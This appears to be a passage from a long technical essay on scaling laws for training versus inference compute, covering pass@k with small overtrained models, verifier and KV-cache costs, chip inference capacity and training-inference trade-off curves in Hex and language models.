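1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

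Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because a question that many attempts have failed to solve is probably hard. This statistical model therefore allows for questions of different difficulty, and the gain from an extra sample can vary between language models.

### What the experiments found

The data came from 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 belonged to an existing set built for Chinchilla-style research. That set doesn't extend to heavily overtrained models, so Roberts and colleagues trained 21 more models on the same web text with the same settings.

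The researchers tested models on eight tasks. Four are public benchmarks: LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA). The other four each contain 1,000 short completions, which the researchers generated with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On every task, the best overtrained model beat the model they label Chinchilla-optimal.

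| Task | Best overtrained model | Its pass@k | "Chinchilla-optimal" model | Its pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M | 49.9% | 455M | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37M | 1.40% | 901M | 0.30% |
| SciQ | 37M | 1.20% | 611M | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M | 0.14% | 611M | 0.07% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M | 14.6% | 901M | 5.8% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M | 57.9% | 901M | 18.4% |
| Cause and effect | 37M | 8.1% | 901M | 1.4% |
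| Spatial reasoning | 37M | 6.0% | 901M | 1.1% |

Some of these scores look very low, since random guessing among ARC-Easy's four options would be right 25% of the time. They are low because the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the exact reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently gets no credit. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts explained that they assume each question has a single correct answer and chose simple datasets for that reason.

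Roberts and colleagues also fitted both models to only the original 85 checkpoints, then predicted the performance of the overtrained ones. The loss model was off by 2.8% and the accuracy model by 8.4%. Roberts suggests in the talk that practitioners may prefer the loss model because of its smaller error, but the two percentages measure different things. A 2.8% error in a loss of 4 is 0.11, which corresponds to an error of about 12% in the probability of a correct answer. Both models also somewhat overestimated the overtrained checkpoints' performance. The Chinchilla formula likewise overestimated performance when Sardana and colleagues fitted it only to short runs.

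### Why the small models win

When p is small, k samples give a success rate of about kp. Putting in k = C_inf/2N gives

pass@k ≈ (C_inf/2) × p/N.

The best model is then the one with the highest success rate per parameter. Halving the model's size helps as long as it cuts the success rate by less than half. On OpenBookQA, if success rates are low on every question, the 901-million-parameter model is right on about 0.27% of attempts and the 37-million-parameter model on about 0.05%. The large model is about five times as likely to be right on each attempt, but the small one gets 24 times as many attempts.

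The inference budget multiplies every model's score equally in this formula, so it doesn't affect which model is best. This may be why Roberts and colleagues' forecasts changed little when they varied the inference budget. The advantage of extra attempts can't last as success rates rise, though, because a model that already succeeds on most questions gains little from another attempt.

The optimum shifts towards smaller models because each sample from a larger model takes more compute. When every model gets the same number of samples, the shift largely disappears, as a chess experiment by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and tested them on puzzles. For each training compute budget, the best model size was much the same whether they measured loss, success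 with one attempt or success with 16 attempts. Chess isn't language, but the result fits the algebra. If the number of samples k doesn't depend on the model size N, the sampling term drops out of the condition for the best size.

### The baselines

The label "Chinchilla-optimal" suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter, but only the LAMBADA baseline is close to that. In five of the eight tasks, the baseline is the largest model in the set, which has 901 million parameters and about 5 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues chose the baselines from the measured results at that training budget, apparently by picking the model that did best on each task with one sample. This fairly represents a developer who ignores sampling, and it also means that most of the baselines are limited to one sample.

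A developer who followed the rule of 20 would train the 455-million-parameter model, which gets 2.2 attempts. Multiplying the number of attempts by some factor can raise the success rate by at most that factor. So if the listed baseline was the best model on a single attempt, the 455-million-parameter model can reach at most 2.2 times the baseline's single-attempt rate. On OpenBookQA that limit is 0.66%, compared with 1.40% for the overtrained model. The same limit leaves it behind the overtrained model on every other task except ARC-Easy, which is too close to call. The choice of baseline therefore makes the gains look larger than they should, but they are probably real.

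The training settings may also have put some models at a disadvantage. All sizes used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. The learning rate also rose to its full value over as many tokens as the model had parameters. This warm-up took nearly a fifth of training for the 901-million-parameter model and 0.03% for the 37-million-parameter one.

### After fine-tuning

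Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune, so Roberts and colleagues repeated the comparison after fine-tuning every model on three of the tasks. In one version the models learned from the questions and answers together, and in the other from the answers alone.

| Task and version | Best overtrained model | Its pass@k | "Chinchilla-optimal" model | Its pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, both | 37M | 2.80% | 901M | 0.45% |
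| OpenBookQA, answers only | 37M | 2.60% | 901M | 0.38% |
| ARC-Easy, both | 149M | 5.6% | 901M | 1.5% |
| ARC-Easy, answers only | 37M | 8.2% | 455M | 3.4% |
| SciQ, both | 149M | 56.1% | 901M | 29.0% |
| SciQ, answers only | 84M | 66.8% | 347M | 57.6% |

The overtrained models still won in every case, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat. Roberts and colleagues note that this agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning. The SciQ results suggest a second cause, which is that the questions were no longer nearly impossible after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, success rates were around 1% or less and the overtrained model led by a factor of more than five. After fine-tuning on the answers, both models solved over half of the questions, the lead shrank to a factor of 1.2, and the best model size more than doubled.

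These fine-tuning runs are mild compared with the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models. At the talk, a questioner suggested that such training could make a model's answers less varied, which would help with one attempt and hurt with many. Roberts replied that the laws don't yet cover how much compute to put into this stage. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning steadily improved models' success with one attempt, but success with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell in the three largest of the four models they examined closely. If language models behave the same way, extra samples help less after reinforcement learning, and the best model is probably larger than a law fitted to base models implies.

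They also used a fitted law to divide a total training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning so as to maximise success on one attempt. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28% when it was 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens did not differ systematically from Chinchilla's, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself seem to call for overtraining.

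### Paying for a verifier

Everything above counts a question as solved if any sample is correct. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, accepts the case for overtraining when coverage is the goal, but objects that it leaves out the resources needed to reliably identify a correct sample. It's hard to see how to do this on LAMBADA, since only the original passage can confirm a guess at its last word.

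Where a verifier is possible, its compute comes out of the same budget. Suppose the developer uses a scorer with 400 million parameters, the size of the small model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained to imitate Weaver. Each sample from the 37-million-parameter model now takes 2 × 437 million FLOP per token, so the budget covers 2.3 samples instead of 27. On OpenBookQA, again assuming that every question is hard, the model's success rate would drop to about 0.12%. The 901-million-parameter model gives only one answer, so it needs no verifier and its success rate stays at 0.30%. The verifier's compute matters less when the sampled model is larger. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same scorer would add only 6% to the compute per sample.

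The verifier's mistakes are harder to eliminate. If it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, then at the OpenBookQA success rates, about 21% of the answers it accepts from the large model would be correct, but only 5% of those from the small model. Relying on the small model therefore requires a more accurate verifier.

The formula also omits answer length. If both models write answers of equal length, it multiplies the compute for both and cancels out. If the small model has to reason for three times as many tokens to reach the same success rate, it can generate 9 samples instead of 27 with the same compute.

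### Long tasks and the theory of skill search

Most of the eight tasks need only a word or a short phrase as an answer. Working out what might change on tasks with longer answers requires a model of how an answer is built step by step. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a walk through a set of learned skills.

A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model's success rate q is its chance of choosing the right skill times its chance of applying that skill correctly. Each step takes the same number of tokens. A failed step wastes its tokens but doesn't undo earlier progress, so the model needs m/q steps on average. The chance of finishing within t steps is the chance of at least m successes in t tries.

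For a task with five skills, a q of 20% and a budget of 50 steps, one chain of 50 steps succeeds 98% of the time. Splitting the budget into five independent chains of ten steps gives only a 15% chance that at least one finishes, because each chain starts from scratch. A tree that tries two versions of every step and uses a perfect verifier to keep the better one completes 25 rounds and succeeds 97% of the time.

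So the single chain is best for a fixed number of tokens, but may not be for fixed compute. Each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, so attention compute grows with the square of the text's length, and several short branches use less of it than one long chain with the same total number of tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues proved that when attention takes up most of the compute, the better method depends on q. The single chain is best if q is close to 1, but if q is very small, a tree with w branches multiplies the success rate by about w^(m/2) for m skills, which is a factor of 32 for four branches and five skills.

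The theory also allows a rough test of the Train-to-Test result on longer tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step right 95% of the time, a model 1/24 the size gets each step right 80% of the time, and neither can recover from a mistake. An attempt at a task with m steps then succeeds with probability q^m, where q is the probability of getting each step right.

| Steps in the task | Large model, one attempt | Small model, 24 attempts |
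|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
| 20 | 36% | 24% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.03% |

Extra samples multiply the small model's chance of success by at most 24, while its disadvantage compounds with every step. The large model becomes more likely to succeed somewhere between 10 and 20 steps.

If the models can notice mistakes and retry, the result reverses. A 50-step task then takes the small model about 63 steps and the large one about 53, but each of the small model's steps uses a twenty-fourth as much compute, ignoring attention. The best model size for long tasks may depend more on whether a model recovers from errors than on how often it makes them. The theory assumes perfect memory of progress and a verifier that never errs, and both assumptions favour small models.

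Ellis-Mohr and colleagues designed their framework to let developers choose N, D and the inference method together. Their case against Chinchilla-style training uses a hypothetical example, so it supports the direction of Roberts and colleagues' result but adds no measurements.

### Larger models and the supply of text

Roberts and colleagues use only models with under 1 billion parameters, but they extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, about 390,000 times their largest budget. This extrapolation spans five and a half orders of magnitude, while Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts of pass@k were reliable over only about two. Roberts and colleagues list testing the recipes at larger scale as future work.

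The closest thing to a large-scale check is LFM2.5-350M, a commercial model that Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens, or about 80,000 per parameter. Roberts reported in the talk that it falls near the forecast trend. The agreement is interesting because training the model took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, some 2,300 times the largest budget in the experiments. But it shows only that one developer chose a model size and token count near the trend, not that the choice was the best one. Testing that would require a larger model trained with the same compute, and nobody has published one.

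Small models may also have limits that a smooth formula doesn't capture. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study in which researchers mixed artificial tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only sufficiently large models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the data. The small ones briefly learned a rare task from an example, but training on common material then overwrote it. In some cases even extremely long training didn't help. A model that never learns a skill has a p of nearly zero on questions that need it, so 27 samples are hardly better than one.

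The supply of text is the other constraint. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule of 20 gives a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A model 24 times smaller would need 139 trillion tokens to use the same compute, nearly four times as many as Qwen3's 36 trillion. A developer without that much text has to repeat some of it. The Chinchilla formula treats repeated tokens as new, so its optimal allocation keeps increasing repetition as compute grows. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds an overfitting penalty that grows faster than linearly with repetition, which changes the optimal allocation.

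The advice can reverse when the supply of text is fixed. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found that with a fixed dataset, the best model size keeps growing with training compute. Its extrapolation to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule does for that much text, spread over several models whose predictions are combined. Such a system would be extremely expensive to run, so this result conflicts with the case for small models when sampling is heavy. No published scaling law yet covers both limited text and heavy sampling.

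The Train-to-Test laws take the training and inference budgets as given, but a developer also has to decide how large each should be. The training budget covers the whole project, while the inference budget covers one token position in one answer. In the main experiment, inference compute would equal training compute after 12.8 billion token positions, or about 26 million answers of 500 tokens each. Moving compute from one budget to the other requires a forecast of use and a more realistic estimate than 2N of the resources inference uses per token.

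## Measuring the real cost of inference

Every inference budget so far has been based on 2N FLOP per token. This reasonably estimates the arithmetic done with the parameters, but a chip generating text often spends most of its time reading data from memory. Two answers with the same FLOP count can therefore differ in cost by a factor of ten or more.

Writing one token at a time uses the chip inefficiently. When a model processes a prompt, all the tokens go through the network together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the parameters again for every new token and does only two operations with each parameter.

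### Sharing the parameters among requests

Providers get around this by *batching*, which means working on many requests at once so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the calculation. Suppose a chip reads W bytes and does F operations per second, and each of the N parameters takes up p bytes. With b requests in the batch, every request gets its next token after

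max(pN/W, 2Nb/F) seconds.

The first term is the time to read the parameters and the second is the time for the arithmetic. Erdil takes the larger of the two because a chip can mostly do both at once. Reading takes the same time however many requests there are, so extra requests are free until the two terms are equal, at

b = pF/2W.

Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8 terabytes per second from memory, according to the reference site *AI Hardware*, and does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At those speeds, the best batch size is about 280 requests. A request run alone would use 280 times as much chip time per token as one in a full batch.

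Splitting the model across more chips speeds up each answer because each chip reads only some of the parameters. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and with enough chips these exchanges add more time than the split saves. Any given hardware therefore has a top speed, however much the provider spends. In Erdil's simple model, running at that speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setup. For Llama 3 70B, the formula gives a top speed of about 240 tokens per second on 26 Nvidia H100 chips. In the 2024 data that Erdil cites, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150.

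Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) uses results from the industry benchmark MLPerf to report how much batching matters on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

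If the hardware costs the same to run in both cases, a token in the second row costs 1/61 as much. The gain is often smaller over the range where a provider operates. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost by a factor of only 2.6.

### Why long answers cost so much more

The chip also has to read the *KV cache*, and batching does little to help with that. The cache stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its *key* and its *value*, so that the system doesn't have to repeat the attention calculations for the whole text at every step. It grows with every token, and the chip reads all of it to produce the next one. Each sample needs its own cache, although samples for the same question can share the part that holds the prompt.

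*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the KV cache of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, takes up 8 GB for 32,000 tokens, or 0.25 MB per token. The cache therefore reaches 0.25 GB by the end of a 1,000-token answer and 7.5 GB by the end of a 30,000-token answer. Its average size during generation is half its final size, so the chip reads about 0.125 TB in total for the short answer and 112 TB for the long one. The table gives times in seconds on one B200 at its peak speed, ignoring the prompt and assuming a batch so large that reading the parameters adds almost no time per answer.

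| Part of the cost | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters (the usual 2N) | 0.028 s | 0.85 s |
| Arithmetic for attention | 0.0004 s | 0.40 s |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.016 s | 14 s |
| Total | 0.044 s | 15 s |

Counting 2N per token, the long answer costs 30 times as much as the short one. Counting everything, it costs about 340 times as much. Cache reads overtake the parameter arithmetic once an answer is longer than about 1,800 tokens. (Adding the rows assumes that reading and arithmetic don't overlap. If they did, the long answer would still take 14 seconds.)

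This also affects the choice between sampling many short answers and using long reasoning. Thirty separate answers of 1,000 tokens contain as many tokens as the long answer and use nearly the same number of FLOPs, but they take about 1.3 seconds of chip time instead of 15.

The table understates the chip time for the long answer in one way, because a large batch may not fit in memory. The B200 has 192 GB and the parameters take up 64 GB, which leaves room for about 500 caches of 1,000 tokens but only 17 of 30,000. With 17 requests sharing the parameter reads, each long answer takes another 14 seconds of chip time. Spreading the model over eight chips makes room for almost 200 long answers and cuts this to about 1.2 seconds each, so a big provider can nearly eliminate the extra time but a small one can't.

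Agents, which call tools and carry a growing history from step to step, need even more memory. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips, notes that agents' long sessions strain the chip's memory and force providers to move caches to slower storage. Discarding the caches is worse. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA and Nebius that served 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip machine. Without extra storage, 60% of the prompt processing was spent recomputing context that the machine had already processed. Keeping the caches on storage drives gave 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in this result, but discarded caches do have to be recomputed when a session needs them again.

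### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few groups of parameters, called *experts*, but the machine has to store every expert. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 TB even when compressed. Storing the parameters alone, without any KV cache, would take eight B200 GPUs.

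The active parameter count also understates memory traffic for large batches. Each token needs only its own experts, but different tokens need different ones, so the chips read nearly all the parameters at every step. In Erdil's formula, reading time depends on total parameters and arithmetic time on active ones, which raises the best batch size by the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 31 for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and 13 billion active. On B200s with 16-bit parameters, the best batch would rise from 280 requests to about 8,600. A provider therefore needs heavy traffic to get the full saving implied by the FLOP count, and will get much less of it with few users.

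Using a mixture of experts doesn't shrink the KV cache, since the cache's size depends on the attention layers. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that recent mixture-of-experts designs cut parameter arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 20, which makes attention an even larger share of what remains.

### Small models that reason at length

Sadhukhan and colleagues put these costs into one unit, the equivalent FLOP, or *eFLOP*. They convert each byte read from memory into the number of operations the chip could have done in the same time, which is about 280 for the B200 figures above. For k samples of L tokens each and a short prompt, the cost is

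k(2NL + rmL² + ImL²).

Here m is the number of values that the cache stores per token, r is the number of attention heads that share each stored value, and I is the conversion rate from bytes to operations. The three terms are the three parts of the cost in the table. They leave out parameter reads, on the assumption that the batch is large.

The attention and cache-read terms grow with the square of the answer's length but depend only weakly on the size of the model. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache 1.18 times as large. Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5 GB cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model. Under the 2N count, a 30,000-token answer takes about 53 times as much compute with Qwen3-32B as with Qwen3-0.6B. When attention and cache reads are included, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

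To see how this changes the best choice, the researchers took Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, limited either the length of their reasoning or the number of attempts, and plotted accuracy on AIME 2024 against the resources used per question. Measured in FLOP, every model size was the best choice over some meaningful range of budgets. Measured in eFLOP, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%, and the 0.6-billion model was best only where accuracy was close to zero. Reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens was worthwhile only for the two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Results were similar for repeated sampling, measured by coverage. Choosing by eFLOP instead of FLOP cut the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

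Counting only FLOP therefore understates the resources small models use when they reason at length. In Sadhukhan and colleagues' example, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about as many FLOP as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter model. When memory is also counted, those 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only 9,000 from the smaller model, which leaves it much less room to make up for its weaker reasoning.

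The 14-billion threshold is less certain. It was 7 billion for the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Qwen3's small models have unusually large caches for their size. In the older OPT family, doubling the parameters made the cache 1.55 times larger, so its small models would compare better with its large ones. The threshold also depends on resource use calculated from a chip's specifications. On a laptop with one user, reading the parameters can take the most time, and Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may then be the better choice.

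*Sparse attention* reads only the parts of the cache that seem most relevant to the next token, so resource use grows roughly in proportion to sequence length rather than to its square. In the same study, a simple version reached the same accuracy with 8.6 times fewer resources, and models of 4 billion parameters and below became competitive again over a wider range of budgets. Developers using sparse attention should recalculate resource use before ruling out small models.

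### When the budget is in dollars

Sardana and colleagues had already moved beyond FLOP in their work on model sizing, and their correction points the other way, towards smaller models. They divide each FLOP count by the *utilisation*, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that is actually in use:

cost = 6ND × c₁/u₁ + 2N × c₂ × (T_in/u_in + T_out/u_out).

Here c₁ and c₂ are the prices of a training FLOP and an inference FLOP at full utilisation, u₁ is utilisation in training, and T_in and T_out are the lifetime numbers of input and output tokens. The researchers set utilisation at 50% for training and for reading prompts, but at 1% for writing answers. An operation used to write an answer therefore takes 50 times as much chip time as one used in training. Cheaper chips and 8-bit arithmetic at inference offset part of the resulting difference in cost.

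With these numbers, a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 1.5 billion requests would spend the least by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens, which lowers the total cost by 17%. The average request has 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, so total demand is about 0.43 trillion tokens. If only FLOP were counted, the saving at that demand would be less than 1%. With 2 trillion tokens of demand, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model uses 1.3% more FLOP than the model of equal quality that minimizes total FLOP, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

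The assumption of 1% utilisation is pessimistic. By Erdil's formula, a B200 would reach 1% with about three requests in the batch, and a busy provider should achieve far higher utilisation. Sardana and colleagues also assume the same utilisation for every model size and answer length, so their dollar figures fit a lightly used service with short answers.

That is why their advice doesn't really contradict *Kinetics*. When answers are short and batches are small, most of the inference time goes to reading parameters, and halving the model's size halves that time. A model for short chats on servers with little traffic should therefore be smaller than the FLOP count suggests. When answers are long and batches are large, most of the time goes to reading caches, which a smaller model barely reduces, so a model for long reasoning on servers with heavy traffic should be larger than the FLOP count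 suggests.

The Train-to-Test laws also charge 2N per token, which matters little for the one-word answers they mostly study.

### Comparing chips by the work they can do

The same problem arises in estimating how much inference a stock of chips can provide. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), published for Epoch AI, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP per second. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the assumed workload per request as 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones.

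On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 is worth about 25 H100s, according to Nexithon Technologies, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It is worth eight H200s, according to the Russian summary. These figures imply that an H200 is worth about three H100s, although the two have the same arithmetic speed and differ mainly in memory. The connections between chips also matter, since the GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the closely related B300 in a group of eight.

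*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to all the chips sold so far. It found that capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 that reflects uncertainty about chip shipments. Peak 8-bit compute grew by a factor of only 2.6, so the amount of agent work per unit of peak compute rose by almost 80%. Converting FLOP into agent requests at the 2025 rate would therefore substantially underestimate capacity in 2026.

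Those figures are modelled capacities for one demanding workload. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the estimate. A service with short prompts would also gain less from the newer chips' memory. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, partly because the next chip, Nvidia's VR200, has only about 2.2 times the modelled capacity of the GB300.

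### Which unit to use

| Question | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How should a training budget be split between parameters and text? | FLOP | Ignores memory and utilisation |
| Which method gets more from one model, at similar answer lengths? | Tokens | A token's cost depends on the model and the context |
| Which model and method should a service run? | Dollars or chip-seconds | Depends on traffic, and prices fall over time |
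| Will a user or an agent get the answer soon enough? | Seconds | Ignores how many chips it takes |

FLOP remain the best unit for comparing training runs, because the count doesn't depend on who owns the chips or how busy they are. Dollars are useful to a buyer, but prices include the provider's margin, so chip-seconds are a better measure of a method's efficiency. For a data center operator, the main limit may be power. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* therefore reports throughput per megawatt as well as per chip and per dollar of rental.

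Inference speed has become more important with agents. According to Epoch AI, a model used to be considered fast enough if it kept up with human reading speed, but agents that work in long loops have made that benchmark obsolete.

The unit of measurement can change which option is more efficient. Suppose a 4-billion-parameter model needs 15,000 tokens to solve a problem and a 14-billion-parameter model needs 8,000. If we count only FLOP from the parameters, the small model uses about half as many. *Kinetics*, which also counts cache reads, estimates that 9,000 tokens from the small model take as many resources as 8,000 from the large one. Because cache reads grow with the square of the length, the small model's 15,000 tokens then take nearly three times the resources of the large model's 8,000. The ranking of longer reasoning and majority voting on MATH-500 also reversed when the unit changed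 from tokens to seconds.

Even the ranking of systems by dollars per token isn't fixed, because the cost depends on how fast they have to answer. SemiAnalysis measured two Nvidia systems on agent workloads at three target speeds.

| Speed for each user | B300, cost per million tokens | GB300 NVL72, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the three | $0.063 | $0.040 |
| Middle | $0.086 | $0.061 |
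| Highest | $0.147 | $0.152 |

The GB300 is over a third cheaper at the lowest speed and slightly more expensive at the highest, where each system serves only about four requests at once.

The unit matters just as much when trading training compute for inference compute. Suppose a model trained with less compute needs ten times as many inference tokens to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, generating ten separate 3,000-token answers instead of one takes ten times the chip time, but generating a single 30,000-token answer takes about 66 times as much. When the extra inference goes into longer reasoning, measuring the trade-off in FLOP can therefore make it look much better than it is.

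## Drawing trade-off curves from games, code and language models

A trade-off curve joins all the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance. To draw one, researchers train models with different amounts of compute, run each with different amounts of inference compute, and measure the performance of each combination. They fit a smooth surface to the results and trace lines of equal performance across it, like contour lines on a map. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of a line shows how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute are needed to save one order of magnitude of training compute.

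Parts of a line can be wasteful. A model that is too large for its training text, for example, may take more compute both to train and to run than a smaller model of the same quality. Researchers therefore keep only the part of the line where using less of one kind of compute means using more of the other. (The curves in this section all count FLOP, with the weaknesses that has for long answers.)

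### Training against search in Hex

Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game only by playing itself, and tested about 2,800 snapshots of them. To choose a move, an agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and the search uses those estimates to decide which continuations to explore.

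Each position in the search tree is a *node* and takes one pass through the network, so the inference compute per move is proportional to the number of nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.1 million FLOP per node for one of Jones's networks. These agents always searched 64 nodes in training, but Jones varied the number from 1 to 512 in the tests.

With ten times more training compute, the agent needed about 15 times less inference compute to reach the same playing strength. This trade-off ends once the search is down to one node. The agent then relies on the network's initial evaluation of the position without looking ahead, so more training can't reduce the search any further.

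Other games show some of the same regularity. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that in Hex, playing strength rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope on every board size, and that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Strength is measured in *Elo*, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for each one the opponent scores. In chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network, trained in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, that reached about 2,400 Elo with 64 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. The extra search gave a large gain with no extra training, although the two ratings come from different tests. One trained network fills only one column of the grid, so it can't show how much training the extra search would have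 replaced.

### Five techniques and their spans

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson extended the idea beyond games. They replicated Jones's experiments and added to them, used the Chinchilla law unchanged, and fitted new surfaces to other researchers' data on pruning and repeated sampling. They set the limit of a useful exchange at 6 to 1, beyond which saving another 1% of one kind of compute takes over 6% more of the other. The *span* is the distance between the two points where a trade-off curve reaches this limit, measured separately for training and inference compute.

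| Technique | Largest span in training (orders of magnitude) | Largest span in inference | Effect of scale on the span | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | None | Language models |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | Falls to zero near perfect play | Hex |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | Grows slightly | Image classifiers |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | Grows | Programming contests |
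| Repeated sampling, costly verification | 1 | 1.45 | None | Programming contests |

The fifth technique was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, but no curve was fitted for it. The table was later used to argue that developers should spend about equally on training and inference.

### Overtraining

The first row needs no new experiments, because it follows from the Chinchilla law. Let C_inf be the inference compute per token, which is 2N, and C_train the training compute, 6ND. Then N = C_inf/2 and D = C_train/3C_inf, and the law becomes

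L = E + A(2/C_inf)^α + B(3C_inf/C_train)^β.

Fixing the loss L turns this into a curve relating the two kinds of compute.

To find its slope, suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller and adds enough training text to keep the loss the same. The extra text needed is r percent, where

r = (αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β).

If a model has 1% fewer parameters (N), it needs about r percent more training data (D) to reach the same performance. Inference compute falls by 1%, while training compute, which is proportional to N × D, rises by about r − 1 percent. At the Chinchilla optimum, r is 1. Models larger than the optimum have an r below 1, so they are wasteful, because a slightly smaller model would need less compute for both training and inference. As models shrink below the optimum, r keeps growing, so each further 1% saving in inference compute requires a larger percentage increase in training compute.

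The 6-to-1 limit cuts off the curve at r = 7 and, near the optimum, at r = 7/6. At r = 7, saving 1% of inference compute takes 6% more training compute. At r = 7/6, saving 1% of training compute takes 6% more inference compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients, moving from r = 7/6 to r = 7 raises training compute by 1.2 orders of magnitude and lowers inference compute by 0.7, as the table shows. The target loss cancels out of the calculation, so the span is the same at every scale.

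When demand is known, Sardana and colleagues' condition for the best model size makes r − 1 equal to lifetime inference compute divided by training compute. A developer who minimises total compute would therefore reach the far end of the span only if lifetime inference took six times as much compute as training.

The result depends heavily on the 6 to 1 limit and on the coefficients. Repeating the calculation with other limits, and with the refitted coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, gives these spans in orders of magnitude.

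| Limit | Training span, original coefficients | Inference span, original coefficients | Training span, refit | Inference span, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 to 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The inference span is fairly stable. The training span nearly triples from the first row to the last, because near the smallest workable model size, a developer can add almost any amount of training and reduce inference compute only slightly.

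With the refit and the 6-to-1 limit, the far end is a model about a fifth of the training-only optimal size, trained on somewhat over 4,000 tokens per parameter. The median open model with 1 to 10 billion parameters, at about 1,040 tokens per parameter, is well inside the span, while the median model under 1 billion is already past the end of it. (This takes the law at its word for very long training runs, where it tends to overestimate the benefit of extra text.)

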